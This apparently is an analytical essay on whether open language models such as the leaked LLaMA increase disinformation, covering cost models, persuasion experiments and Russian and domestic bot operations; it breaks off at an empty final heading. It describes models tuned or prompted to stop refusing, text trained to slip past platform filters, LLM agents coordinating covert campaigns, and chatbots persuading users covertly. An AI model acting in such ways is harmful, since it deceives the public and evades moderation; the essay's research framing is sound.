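# Kapoor and Narayanan's "The LLaMA is out of the bag" and the fear of AI disinformation

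## What did the post argue, and what was it answering?

*The LLaMA is out of the bag* is a short blog post that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published in March 2023, just after a powerful language model belonging to Meta leaked onto the internet. Many experts expected scams and propaganda to multiply. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted this because propagandists could already produce lies very cheaply, so they argued that a model that made lies even cheaper would not necessarily change much.

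Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton. Kapoor, who had earlier worked at Facebook, was a doctoral candidate there. They wrote the post for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, which they have since renamed AI as Normal Technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute, where Narayanan was then a visiting researcher, also published it on its site.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Training produces a set of weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. ChatGPT users don't have a copy. They send prompts to OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's supervision. *On the Societal Impact of Open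 Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that a developer cannot undo such a release and by default cannot see what people do with the copies.

Disinformation is false information spread with intent to deceive; "misinformation" also covers falsehoods spread without that intent. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape the opinions or behaviour of a public. Researchers and social media platforms had documented hundreds of these operations by the time of the leak, according to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). Kapoor and Narayanan recommended this overview as a good guide to *hypothetical* misuse (their emphasis).

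### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters (weights), under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to "prevent misuse".

This arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent, a link for peer-to-peer downloading, on the message board 4chan. Meta would not confirm that the files were real, but an engineer who compared them with the official release told reporters that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) repeats Vice's description of the leak as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI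 model had leaked to the public. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the weights had leaked "predictably". Replying to a colleague below Kapoor and Narayanan's post, one of the two explained why: thousands of people had access, many in the technology world resented companies for hoarding such models, and only one of them had to leak it.

The leak made a strong model available to people with some skill and some money. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many benchmarks, and it ran on a single specialised chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. But LLaMA lacked the further training that makes ChatGPT easy to talk to, and The Verge warned that it would do very little for the average internet user. The hardware requirements soon fell. By the end of March, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading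 open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan cited a compressed model based on LLaMA that ran on a 2020 MacBook Air.

The post is undated, but it opens by placing Meta's announcement "ten days ago", which dates the post to Monday 6 March. The Verge quoted it two days later.

### The alarm

The fear of AI disinformation predated the LLaMA leak. In February 2019 OpenAI began releasing GPT-2 in stages, saying that people might otherwise use it to mass-produce false messages. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* recalled this and said the world would now find out whether OpenAI had been right.

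The critic Kapoor and Narayanan name is Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who writes often about the failings of language models. Just after ChatGPT's release, Marcus wrote in *AI's Jurassic Park moment* (December 2022) that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". Marcus's reasons were cost and volume. Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 election, whereas a custom-trained language model now cost a one-time sum of less than $500,000, and the price was falling. On volume, Marcus cited a 2016 RAND report on the Russian "firehose of propaganda", a method that relies on sheer quantity to confuse people. Marcus wrote that the unreliability of language models is a virtue for this kind of propagandist, who does not mind that they make things up.

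The leak set off more warnings. "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," tweeted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called using LLaMA to generate spam or disinformation "eminently possible", though more specialised abuse would take technical skill. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told the outlet that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried more broadly that because nobody knows everything these models can do, each one that circulates gives someone another chance to find a dangerous capability. Clark's remarks came out on the same Monday as the post, so Kapoor and Narayanan were responding to a general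 mood more than to these particular people.

Three months later the worry had reached Congress. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA's potential for misuse in "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment" and other harms. Their list doesn't mention disinformation. As an example, they showed that LLaMA will write a note that poses as someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refuses to do. The actual uses of LLaMA they cited were fairly mild. People had automated their Tinder conversations with it, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on it that gave incorrect and troubling answers. The senators acknowledged that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws, and that closed ones concentrate expertise in a few firms.

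### The argument

Kapoor and Narayanan begin by noting that models "only slightly less capable" than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for years. People had also been predicting a wave of malicious use for years, by which Kapoor and Narayanan mean use intended to harm the recipient. Yet they knew of no documented case of it apart from a research study.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether LLaMA was only "slightly" better than earlier open models. Blumenthal and Hawley saw it as a "significant increase" in the sophistication of the models available to the public. If propagandists were waiting for a model that wrote well enough, we can't infer much from their lack of interest in GPT-J about what they would do with a better one. Soon after publication, the software engineer Grady Booch pointed to criminals who were experimenting with ChatGPT to create malware, and Kapoor and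 Narayanan added the examples to the post. They accepted that it would count against open release if such malware were used in attacks or if open models increased its supply, but noted that cybercriminals don't lack technical expertise anyway.

Kapoor and Narayanan think it unlikely that malicious uses such as propaganda were happening unreported, because so much other misuse of language models had come to light. Students had cheated on homework. Bot-written submissions had swamped a science-fiction magazine and a question-and-answer site. CNET had published investment advice full of errors, and a university had sent a bot-written condolence message after a shooting.

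The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. An editor who receives many bad stories notices the problem and has every reason to complain, while a covert operation tries to keep its targets from noticing anything. Matthew Salganik, a colleague, raised a version of this difficulty with Kapoor and Narayanan. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that language models would make propaganda harder to discover, since investigators often catch a campaign because its accounts post identical text.

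In all of these known cases, someone wanted to save time or make money, which Kapoor and Narayanan count as non-malicious. Such misuse does not depend on open models. OpenAI can try to train ChatGPT to refuse requests for misinformation, but it cannot stop students from using it to write essays. So only malicious use could be evidence that the leak had made things worse. The distinction also rules out some of Marcus's evidence. He had called the flood of ChatGPT answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the first front of the tidal wave, but Kapoor and Narayanan would class it as non-malicious.

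The post's central claim comes from Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who later co-authored work on open models with Kapoor and Narayanan. Lazar had suggested that people exaggerate the danger of disinformation written by LLMs, since "the cost of producing lies" is not what limits an influence operation. Kapoor and Narayanan agree. If writing took up a twentieth of an operation's spending, for example, making it free would make the operation only five per cent cheaper, which would not let it grow much.

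Kapoor and Narayanan give no figures for this, though Marcus's partly fill the gap. A million dollars a month is not much money for a state, and it paid for whole troll farms, whereas half a million buys only a tool for generating text. Goldstein and colleagues list four things a propagandist needs to use a language model well: a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the output, and an audience whose beliefs respond. The leak provided the first two, but not the means of spreading the output or the responsive audience.

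Goldstein and colleagues also offer a good reply, however, which is that more people may decide to produce propaganda when it gets cheaper. A cost that the Russian government could easily afford might well have stopped a small political faction or a firm that sells propaganda for hire. Kapoor and Narayanan do not discuss these newcomers or address Marcus's point about volume. Their claim is most convincing for established, well-funded operations.

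### Spam, and a correction

Spam, they suggest, might work in the same way. Writing the email takes almost no effort, and the hard part is finding the tiny fraction of people who will fall for the scam. They cite a "classic paper" in which Cormac Herley argues that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose. Sensible people delete such a message, so whoever answers it is likely to be gullible enough to be worth the scammer's time. If Herley is right, a machine that writes more persuasive emails would help a scammer little, and might even make the job harder by attracting replies from people who will never pay.

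Then Jenna Burrell, who had spent years on field research, objected that Herley's paper rested on thought experiments. Herley assumes that scammers need not mention Nigeria because they could just as well move the money through another country, but Burrell said such transfers are not easy in practice. Herley's theory also implies that the stories should have become less plausible over time, but they became more plausible. Kapoor and Narayanan added the objections to the post and called them a "compelling reason" not to rely on Herley about scams from Nigeria. The copy at the Knight First Amendment Institute still has the original passage without the correction.

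The analogy with spam can hold without Herley's paper, since finding victims may be hard for other reasons. But Burrell's second objection also weakens the analogy somewhat. If scammers worked over the years to make their stories more believable, the quality of the writing mattered to them, and a language model provides good writing.

### The test and the caveats

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they "could be wrong about this" and expect "important counterarguments" from people like Marcus. They propose a test now that LLaMA is public. If reports of malicious misuse remain "conspicuously absent in the next few months", they argue, people should rethink the risk.

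Kapoor and Narayanan do not say how many reports of misuse would count, or how far estimates should fall without them. How far they should fall depends on how likely misuse is to be discovered. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that propagandists are using the model. If such use would have a four-in-five chance of coming to light within a few months, then a few months without reports should lower the estimate to about 17 per cent. If the chance of discovery is only one in five, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent.

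Kapoor and Narayanan take no position on whether developers should release their models openly, a question they call "too complex to tackle here", though a low risk of misuse would be one argument in favour. They warn readers about claims of misuse that come without evidence, because the companies that build these models have an interest in keeping them proprietary. They also doubt that restricting the supply of misinformation can achieve much compared with giving people the knowledge and tools to defend themselves.

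They also ask for better evidence from companies that host language models, which should publish audits of how people use and abuse them, and from social media platforms, which should study how much LLM-generated misinformation they carry. The hosts' audits would miss anyone who ran the leaked LLaMA on a private machine, so the platforms' studies would matter more for the case that prompted the post.

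The post's most important caveat is in the reading list at the end. Commenting on Goldstein and colleagues and on a paper by Daniel Kang and others about evading language models' content filters, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a personalised conversation can persuade far better than a single untargeted message. They call this ability, rather than cheaper text, "probably the biggest threat from LLMs" for both disinformation and fraud. An argument about the cost of messages does not address this threat, because no earlier tool could hold a separate conversation with each of a million people.

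In the March post, Kapoor and Narayanan deny that the cost of production is what limits disinformation, but they do not say what does. For spam they name the search for victims as the limit, while for disinformation they only recommend a TrendLabs report on the market for producing and disseminating it. About three weeks later, they wrote in AI Snake Oil that "Distributing disinformation is the hard part." In June, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, said that distribution "has always been" the bottleneck and that generative AI gives bad actors lower costs and "not new capabilities". The claim about capabilities is hard to reconcile with what Kapoor and Narayanan had written in March about personalised conversation.

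## Is spreading disinformation harder than producing it?

In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a June 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that the limit they had in mind was distribution. This means getting content in front of people through followers, influencers, advertising, platform ranking or replies to others' posts. They accepted that generative AI makes false text, images and video much cheaper to produce, and that it may help propagandists write convincingly for foreign audiences. But they argued that getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI "does nothing to reduce this cost".

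### The Pentagon hoax

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example was an AI-generated image, posted on Twitter a few weeks before they wrote, that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon. It was a poor fake, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the local fire department soon debunked it. It still caused a brief panic and moved the stock market.

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI had little to do with this. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked too, and a hoaxer hoping to crash the market could have paid a digital artist for ten minutes' work. The image spread because the account had a blue tick, a verification mark that Twitter had begun to sell, and so looked like a news organisation. Several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers then reposted it.

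The example shows that distribution decided whether the hoax worked, but not that distribution was expensive. The tick was cheap, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, and the reposts cost the hoaxer nothing. The hoaxer needed a few people with large followings to make a mistake, which money can't reliably buy. So the argument is stronger as a claim about scarce attention than about cost.

The argument also applies only to harms that need an audience. The essay treats targeted phishing emails like disinformation, because mail filters look at the sender as well as the text, and browsers block many of the links that get through. But a scammer who clones a relative's voice needs to reach only one person, and a fake pornographic image can hurt its victim without spreading widely. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about AI in those cases.

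### Who wants more of it?

In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan added an argument about demand in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. People look for information that fits their worldview, so false stories succeed mostly with those who already agree. These people will accept a crude fake and may share it knowing it is false. Their opponents are likely to resist even a well-made one. Additional falsehoods are therefore "competing for the same eyeballs", and most will go to a small group of partisans who already consume plenty.

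The December argument differs from the June one, which was that reaching people is difficult. In December, the claim is that propagandists can reach their audience easily enough, but the audience can't take in any more disinformation. If AI made distribution effortless, only the December argument would still hold.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that the demand argument may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where the leading parties are about equally able to reach voters. Their own Pentagon example seems to fall outside the argument, because investors who sold shares that morning presumably had no political wish to believe in an explosion. When news breaks suddenly, there are no existing falsehoods about it, so an early picture may face almost no competition.

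### What cheaper text saves

Suppose an influence operation costs $100, including $10 to produce content. If AI cuts production costs by 90 per cent, the operation still costs $91, and the same budget buys about a tenth more of it. If production takes $80 of the $100, the same cut reduces the total to $28, and the budget buys more than three and a half times as much. The effect depends on production's share of the total cost, for which the June essay gives no figure.

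In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Musser, a researcher at CSET, modelled the cost of producing disinformation. Musser took wages and workloads mainly from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms, and estimated that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, at an average cost of 44 cents a post.

In the AI version, a language model drafts the posts and a person checks them. The cost of a usable post is then

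(w / αL + c) / p

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster checking is than writing, c is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are good enough to use. Musser lets α vary from 2 to 10 and c from a small fraction of a cent to 2.4 cents. At the midpoints of these ranges, a post that costs 36 cents to write by hand costs about 9 cents with a model whose drafts are usable three times out of four.

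Since c is so small, the model pays for itself roughly when α is greater than 1/p. On average, only a quarter of the drafts need to be usable for this to happen. A highly reliable model could cut content costs by up to 70 per cent. With three-quarters of drafts usable, a campaign of ten million tweets would save about $3 million, with a 95 per cent range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. That campaign size is realistic for a government, since Musser estimates from Twitter's releases that accounts linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million tweets, as had accounts linked to Saudi Arabia. The weakest input is probably α, which Musser had to borrow from studies of programmers using AI to write code.

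The model leaves out the cost of distribution. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. According to a press report cited in the paper, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a budget of $10 million in 2014 and set aside half of it to pay out in cash, probably as wages. As a rough estimate, if all of those wages paid for writing, production would account for $50 of our imaginary $100, and a 70 per cent saving on it would cut the total to $65. This probably overstates the saving, since some of the staff must have done other work, but making a budget go about half as far again would still be worthwhile.

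Musser, however, has in mind an outfit that has already paid for its accounts. Each additional post costs it little apart from the writing, so AI removes most of the cost of expanding. Kapoor and Narayanan can still answer that the additional post goes to the same followers as the last one. But that is the demand argument, and the June argument about cost doesn't support it.

Musser's model also applies to the leak of LLaMA. If the only available model were hosted by a company and three-quarters of its drafts were usable, the company could eliminate the propagandist's entire $3 million saving with about a 4 per cent chance of detecting misuse in each draft, provided it closed the accounts responsible. Once an open model is nearly as good (70 per cent usable), monitoring can cost the propagandist at most about $740,000, because beyond that point switching to the open model is cheaper. Open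 models therefore make monitoring much less useful, whatever their effect on the price of text.

### Is volume a weapon in itself?

A commenter on the March post wrote that Lazar's point "assumes influence operations are already maxed out in their scale or effectiveness", and called that assumption ludicrous. Marcus's "firehose" argument is related, since a propagandist who wants to confuse people may not need anyone to believe a particular lie.

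Production can be a large expense for an operation that posts at high volume. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, and notes that a campaign meant only to distract could do without human checkers. At 44 cents each, human-written comments on that scale would cost nearly $200 million a year, while fully automated ones, at about a cent each, would cost around $5 million. The 44-cent figure is based on Russian wages, so the comparison is rough, but the saving is too big to dismiss.

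On a platform that ranks its content, a million posts from accounts without followers would mostly go unseen and so confuse few people. Flooding works better where someone has to look at everything that arrives. The bot-written stories that swamped a science-fiction magazine in early 2023 didn't need followers, because the editors had to deal with every submission. Comment threads and hashtags that show the newest posts first can be flooded in the same way.

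Producing more fakes also gives more chances for one to spread. Suppose each fake has a one in 10,000 chance of being shared by a large account, as the Pentagon image was. Someone who makes a hundred fakes has a 1 per cent chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance. In practice the odds would worsen as platforms removed accounts and users grew warier. But if distribution depends partly on luck, cheap production helps with distribution too, and it is too strong to say that AI does "nothing" to the cost of distribution.

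### Can AI make distribution cheaper?

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who credits a conversation with Kapoor for much of his thinking on the subject, argued in Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* that language models can make disinformation easier to spread. Large platforms filter every post, especially those from new accounts, but a propagandist could train a language model against such filters until its text looked authentic enough to pass. Lambert expected platforms that judge posts mainly by their content to suffer badly, and named Bluesky and Twitter among those at risk. He conceded that much moderation relies on internet addresses, accounts and behaviour, which better writing doesn't disguise, and that companies like Meta would probably cope.

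Passing a filter also only gets a post published. In email that is most of the difficulty, since a message that reaches the inbox has a fair chance of being seen, but a social media post still has to find an audience. Lambert's argument does show that the two costs are connected. Repeated text often exposes fake accounts, so an account that can vary its wording may last longer and need replacing less often.

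Running a network of accounts also takes labour, and AI agents might do some of it. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network modelled on X. Ten agents acted as operators instructed to promote a candidate and a hashtag, while forty played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. All fifty ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight successor to the LLaMA model that leaked in 2023.

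The researchers told some operators only the goal, told others who their teammates were as well, and had a third set also discuss strategy regularly. Knowing their teammates was enough to make the operators coordinate closely. The share of their reposts that went to one another rose from 82 to 96 per cent, and was 94 per cent among those who also discussed strategy. Ordinary users reposted each of the operators' posts 0.75 times on average when the operators knew only the goal and 1.19 times when they discussed strategy. But the number of comments and the diversity of the audience hardly changed. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as calling the threat "already technically possible".

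The experiment is persuasive evidence that agents can coordinate without a human directing each step, but much weaker evidence about reach. A fifth of the simulated accounts belonged to the campaign, and half of the posts recommended to each user came from randomly chosen accounts that the user did not follow. Real propagandists start with less favorable conditions. The experiment compared AI agents only with other AI agents, so it doesn't show whether they spread messages more cheaply than people do. Each condition ran only three times, and the audience consisted of language models.

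Coordination also puts the operators at risk of being detected. Luceri and his colleagues suggest that platforms look more at how accounts interact than at what they post. A group whose members make 96 per cent of their reposts from one another should stand out, however natural each post sounds.

### Conversation

Perhaps the best objection came from a reader of the June summary in AI as Normal Technology, who said that software that can argue with each recipient individually, and keep arguing, is a "step change" and not just a cheaper way to do the same thing. Kapoor and Narayanan's own remark in March about personalised conversation supports this objection.

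Later experiments support the reader's point about conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with a model moved British participants' opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a single message from it. The experiments give less support to the fear of personalisation. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference in the same research.

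People can hold conversations too, so AI might only make an old method cheaper. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared people with AI in four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

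The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by about 8, professional canvassers by about 7 and ordinary people by about 5. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21p compared with the control group, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity increased it by about 7p.

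The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from writing more text, faster. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the debaters, who by then had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The speed of production therefore matters a great deal once somebody is listening.

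But an AI can persuade people only if they listen to it. The participants in these experiments had signed up to talk, for about £12 an hour, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, each conversation cost about £2.80 in participants' time, probably many times the cost of generating the AI's replies. The AI's effect also shrank from 13 points to about 2 after five to ten months.

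Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were not expecting an argument. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

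Perhaps the policy seldom came up, or perhaps an argument is weak when it has to stay hidden. The first explanation would fit the distribution argument better. Either way, Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger, because chatbots "cannot force users into overt persuasion". Chen, Kalla and Le found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that campaign advertisements are less persuasive than the leading models. Advertisements do, however, reach people who never agreed to a discussion.

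Campaigns have begun to find that few people reply to chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by 13 points, the average shift among targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

A fair comparison has to include both the cost of reaching people and the chance of persuading them, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues did in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). Simon reports their estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Saving between a quarter and a half would help a campaign, but the saving should be much larger if talking to voters were the main expense, because conversation with a chatbot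 is nearly free.

All this concerns persuaders who have to find an audience. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has one, while someone who downloads an open model gets the persuasive ability without the users. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to firms that decide which positions their models will argue for. The covert experiment is the more relevant evidence for such firms, and its effect was one point on one policy after eight weeks.

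## Did propagandists use open models, and did it help them?

Propagandists did use open models, but the two best-documented cases date from 2024, more than a year after LLaMA leaked. In both, the operators switched from OpenAI's closed models. The earliest campaign that researchers have studied closely for its use of a language model began using one in September 2023, and that model was also closed. Other cases from 2023 may have gone unnoticed.

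Kapoor and Narayanan's test in March was whether there would still be no reports of malicious misuse over the next few months. They did fairly well on this test for propaganda, but would have done worse for images. By February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues accepted that people had used open image models to make "vast amounts" of sexual pictures of others without their consent.

### A news site changes its methods

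DC Weekly was a fake American news site with fictional journalists, part of a Russian operation that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. The operators used it to publish invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, among ordinary news. Until 20 September 2023 they copied the ordinary news almost word for word, largely from the American opinion site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite it with a slant.

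Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, treated the switch as a natural experiment and compared articles from before and after it, using the 22,889 the site posted between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. They used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that something else, such as the staff or the budget, changed at the same time.

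They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. They fitted a statistical model that divides each article among 28 topics, and calculated each article's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this measures how much each article mixes topics. A site with 28 articles on 28 different subjects would also score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth, since the operators could now take stories from Fox News, or translate them from Russian state media, and have the model add the tone they wanted.

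Wack and colleagues tested persuasion by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' claims. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

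The site therefore got more text of about the same quality. But copying and pasting had already cost almost nothing, as Lazar's point about the cost of lies would suggest. In Musser's cost model, AI replaces paid writers, but DC Weekly's routine news had needed very little writing. The main gain was probably that rewriting hid the copying. A search for a sentence from a rewritten article found nothing, where previously it would have found the original.

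The stories that spread were the invented ones. A claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts reached tens of thousands of social media users, and members of Congress repeated it. Another story, from October 2023, was that Zelensky's wife had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. It relied on a video interview with a supposed former employee, who turned out to be a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg.

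### CopyCop gets its own server

DC Weekly was part of a network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow, very likely runs the websites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The Washington Post (2024) reached a similar view after reviewing more than 150 documents obtained by a European intelligence service. Dougan denied running the sites or taking money from the Russian government.

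According to the Post, Dougan's sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems in spring 2024. Dougan pressed for a server that could generate text without them, and the GRU provided funding. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, published that December, gives much the same account and adds that the GRU helped pay rent on the apartment that housed the server.

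Neither the Post nor the Treasury names the model. Recorded Future thinks it was probably one of two versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other developers had altered to stop them refusing requests. Dougan had mentioned an "uncensored" Llama at a round table in Moscow. A French television interview showed code on his screen for running models locally, and one of the network's articles contained a stray model message giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to Llama 3's cutoff of March 2023. The analysts then picked the two most popular altered versions that fitted this evidence. The evidence that CopyCop ran its own model is strong, but the choice of particular versions is closer to an educated guess.

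The Post reports an "explosion" of output after the server arrived, and says the network's audience grew "dramatically", from 37.7 million views in May 2024 to 64 million by October. The October figure, from the disinformation tracker NewsGuard, counts all views since September 2023. If the May figure is also a running total, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million a month afterwards, a small increase for a period that included most of an American presidential campaign.

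Most of the network's AI-written articles seem to have attracted hardly any attention. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes 120 websites registered in three days and more than 1,000 invented journalists, and reports that the AI-generated articles had "little to no amplification on social media" by early June. This was before the new server, but the results were similar a year later. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future traced to January 2025, only six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media, while the other 29 just republished rewritten news.

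The targeted stories, which the analysts thought people had probably written, did much better. Pro-Russian influencers promoted them, sometimes using the same script within minutes of each other. In October 2024, a fake video accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abusing a student got nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day. Researchers told The Washington Post that Dougan's network was probably behind it. NewsGuard thought the accuser in the video was probably AI-generated, so AI may have helped the successful stories too, but a text model like Llama 3 could not have made the footage.

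Recorded Future also compares CopyCop with Portal Kombat, another Russian network. Portal Kombat probably produces more content, but CopyCop's stories repeatedly break out across several platforms. This is about as direct a comparison of production with distribution as the case studies offer, and it supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument.

The bulk articles may still have been useful to the operators because they make the site look like a working newspaper to someone who follows a link to a fabricated scandal. The articles may also influence chatbots, which can pick them up from search results or training data. Dougan has openly described this as a goal. The argument that extra falsehoods compete for the same limited attention doesn't cover this use, because fatigue and political preference don't limit what a chatbot takes in. Recorded Future warns about this use but doesn't measure how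 well it works.

### Bots that only reply

*Digital Yard Signs* (2024), by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, documents the clearest case of a switch to an open model. Linvill and Warren found at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024. Most of the political posts supported Republican candidates, and many other posts were about sport, probably to make the accounts look normal. In May, one account replied to a senator by introducing itself as "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". In June, the network switched to Dolphin, an open model tuned to refuse less, and the posts often included Dolphin's name. The paper's references describe versions of Dolphin built on models from the French company Mistral, so this case is not evidence about LLaMA.

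Some posts also contained fragments of instructions that Dolphin's creator had published to stop the model from refusing requests. According to the instructions, the model will receive a $2,000 tip each time it obeys, and a kitten will be killed each time it resists. Even so, one account posted that it could not write a tweet because doing so went against its programming.

By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about four reposts or likes per 100 posts. The accounts had an average of 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. But they posted only in reply to other people, so anyone reading those threads might see their posts, and a typical post got several dozen views. At 36 views each, 130,000 posts would have had about 4.7 million views, roughly what the Walz video got in a day.

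The operators got these views cheaply, which counts against the claim that distribution is the expensive part. They reached other people's audiences by replying to their posts, and this depended on AI because each reply had to fit the post above it. A human troll could have written the replies, but at Musser's average of 44 cents a post, 130,000 of them would have cost about $57,000. How much the views achieved is a separate question. Linvill and Warren compare the posts to yard signs, which people notice in passing. The accounts never answered anyone who replied to them, so they didn't use conversation to persuade people.

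Linvill and Warren doubt that a lone enthusiast or a foreign state ran the network, and think it possible or even likely that a domestic campaign did. If so, the campaign may be one of the newcomers that cheap text could attract to propaganda. The network's output rose sharply in mid-June, around the time it switched to Dolphin, but a presidential debate followed later that month, and the operators may just have been preparing for the election.

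Replying does not help an account if the platform removes it before anyone sees its posts. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about American data centres in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag in X's screenshots, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The search found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said, whereas X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

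Linvill's search covered one hashtag, and X has not said what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. The case also has little to do with open models. OpenAI had reported in June that the people behind the same campaign were using ChatGPT through software that hid their location. Other state-backed propagandists still pay for closed models. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes OpenAI invoices from a Russian operation in the Central African Republic.

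### Would anyone notice?

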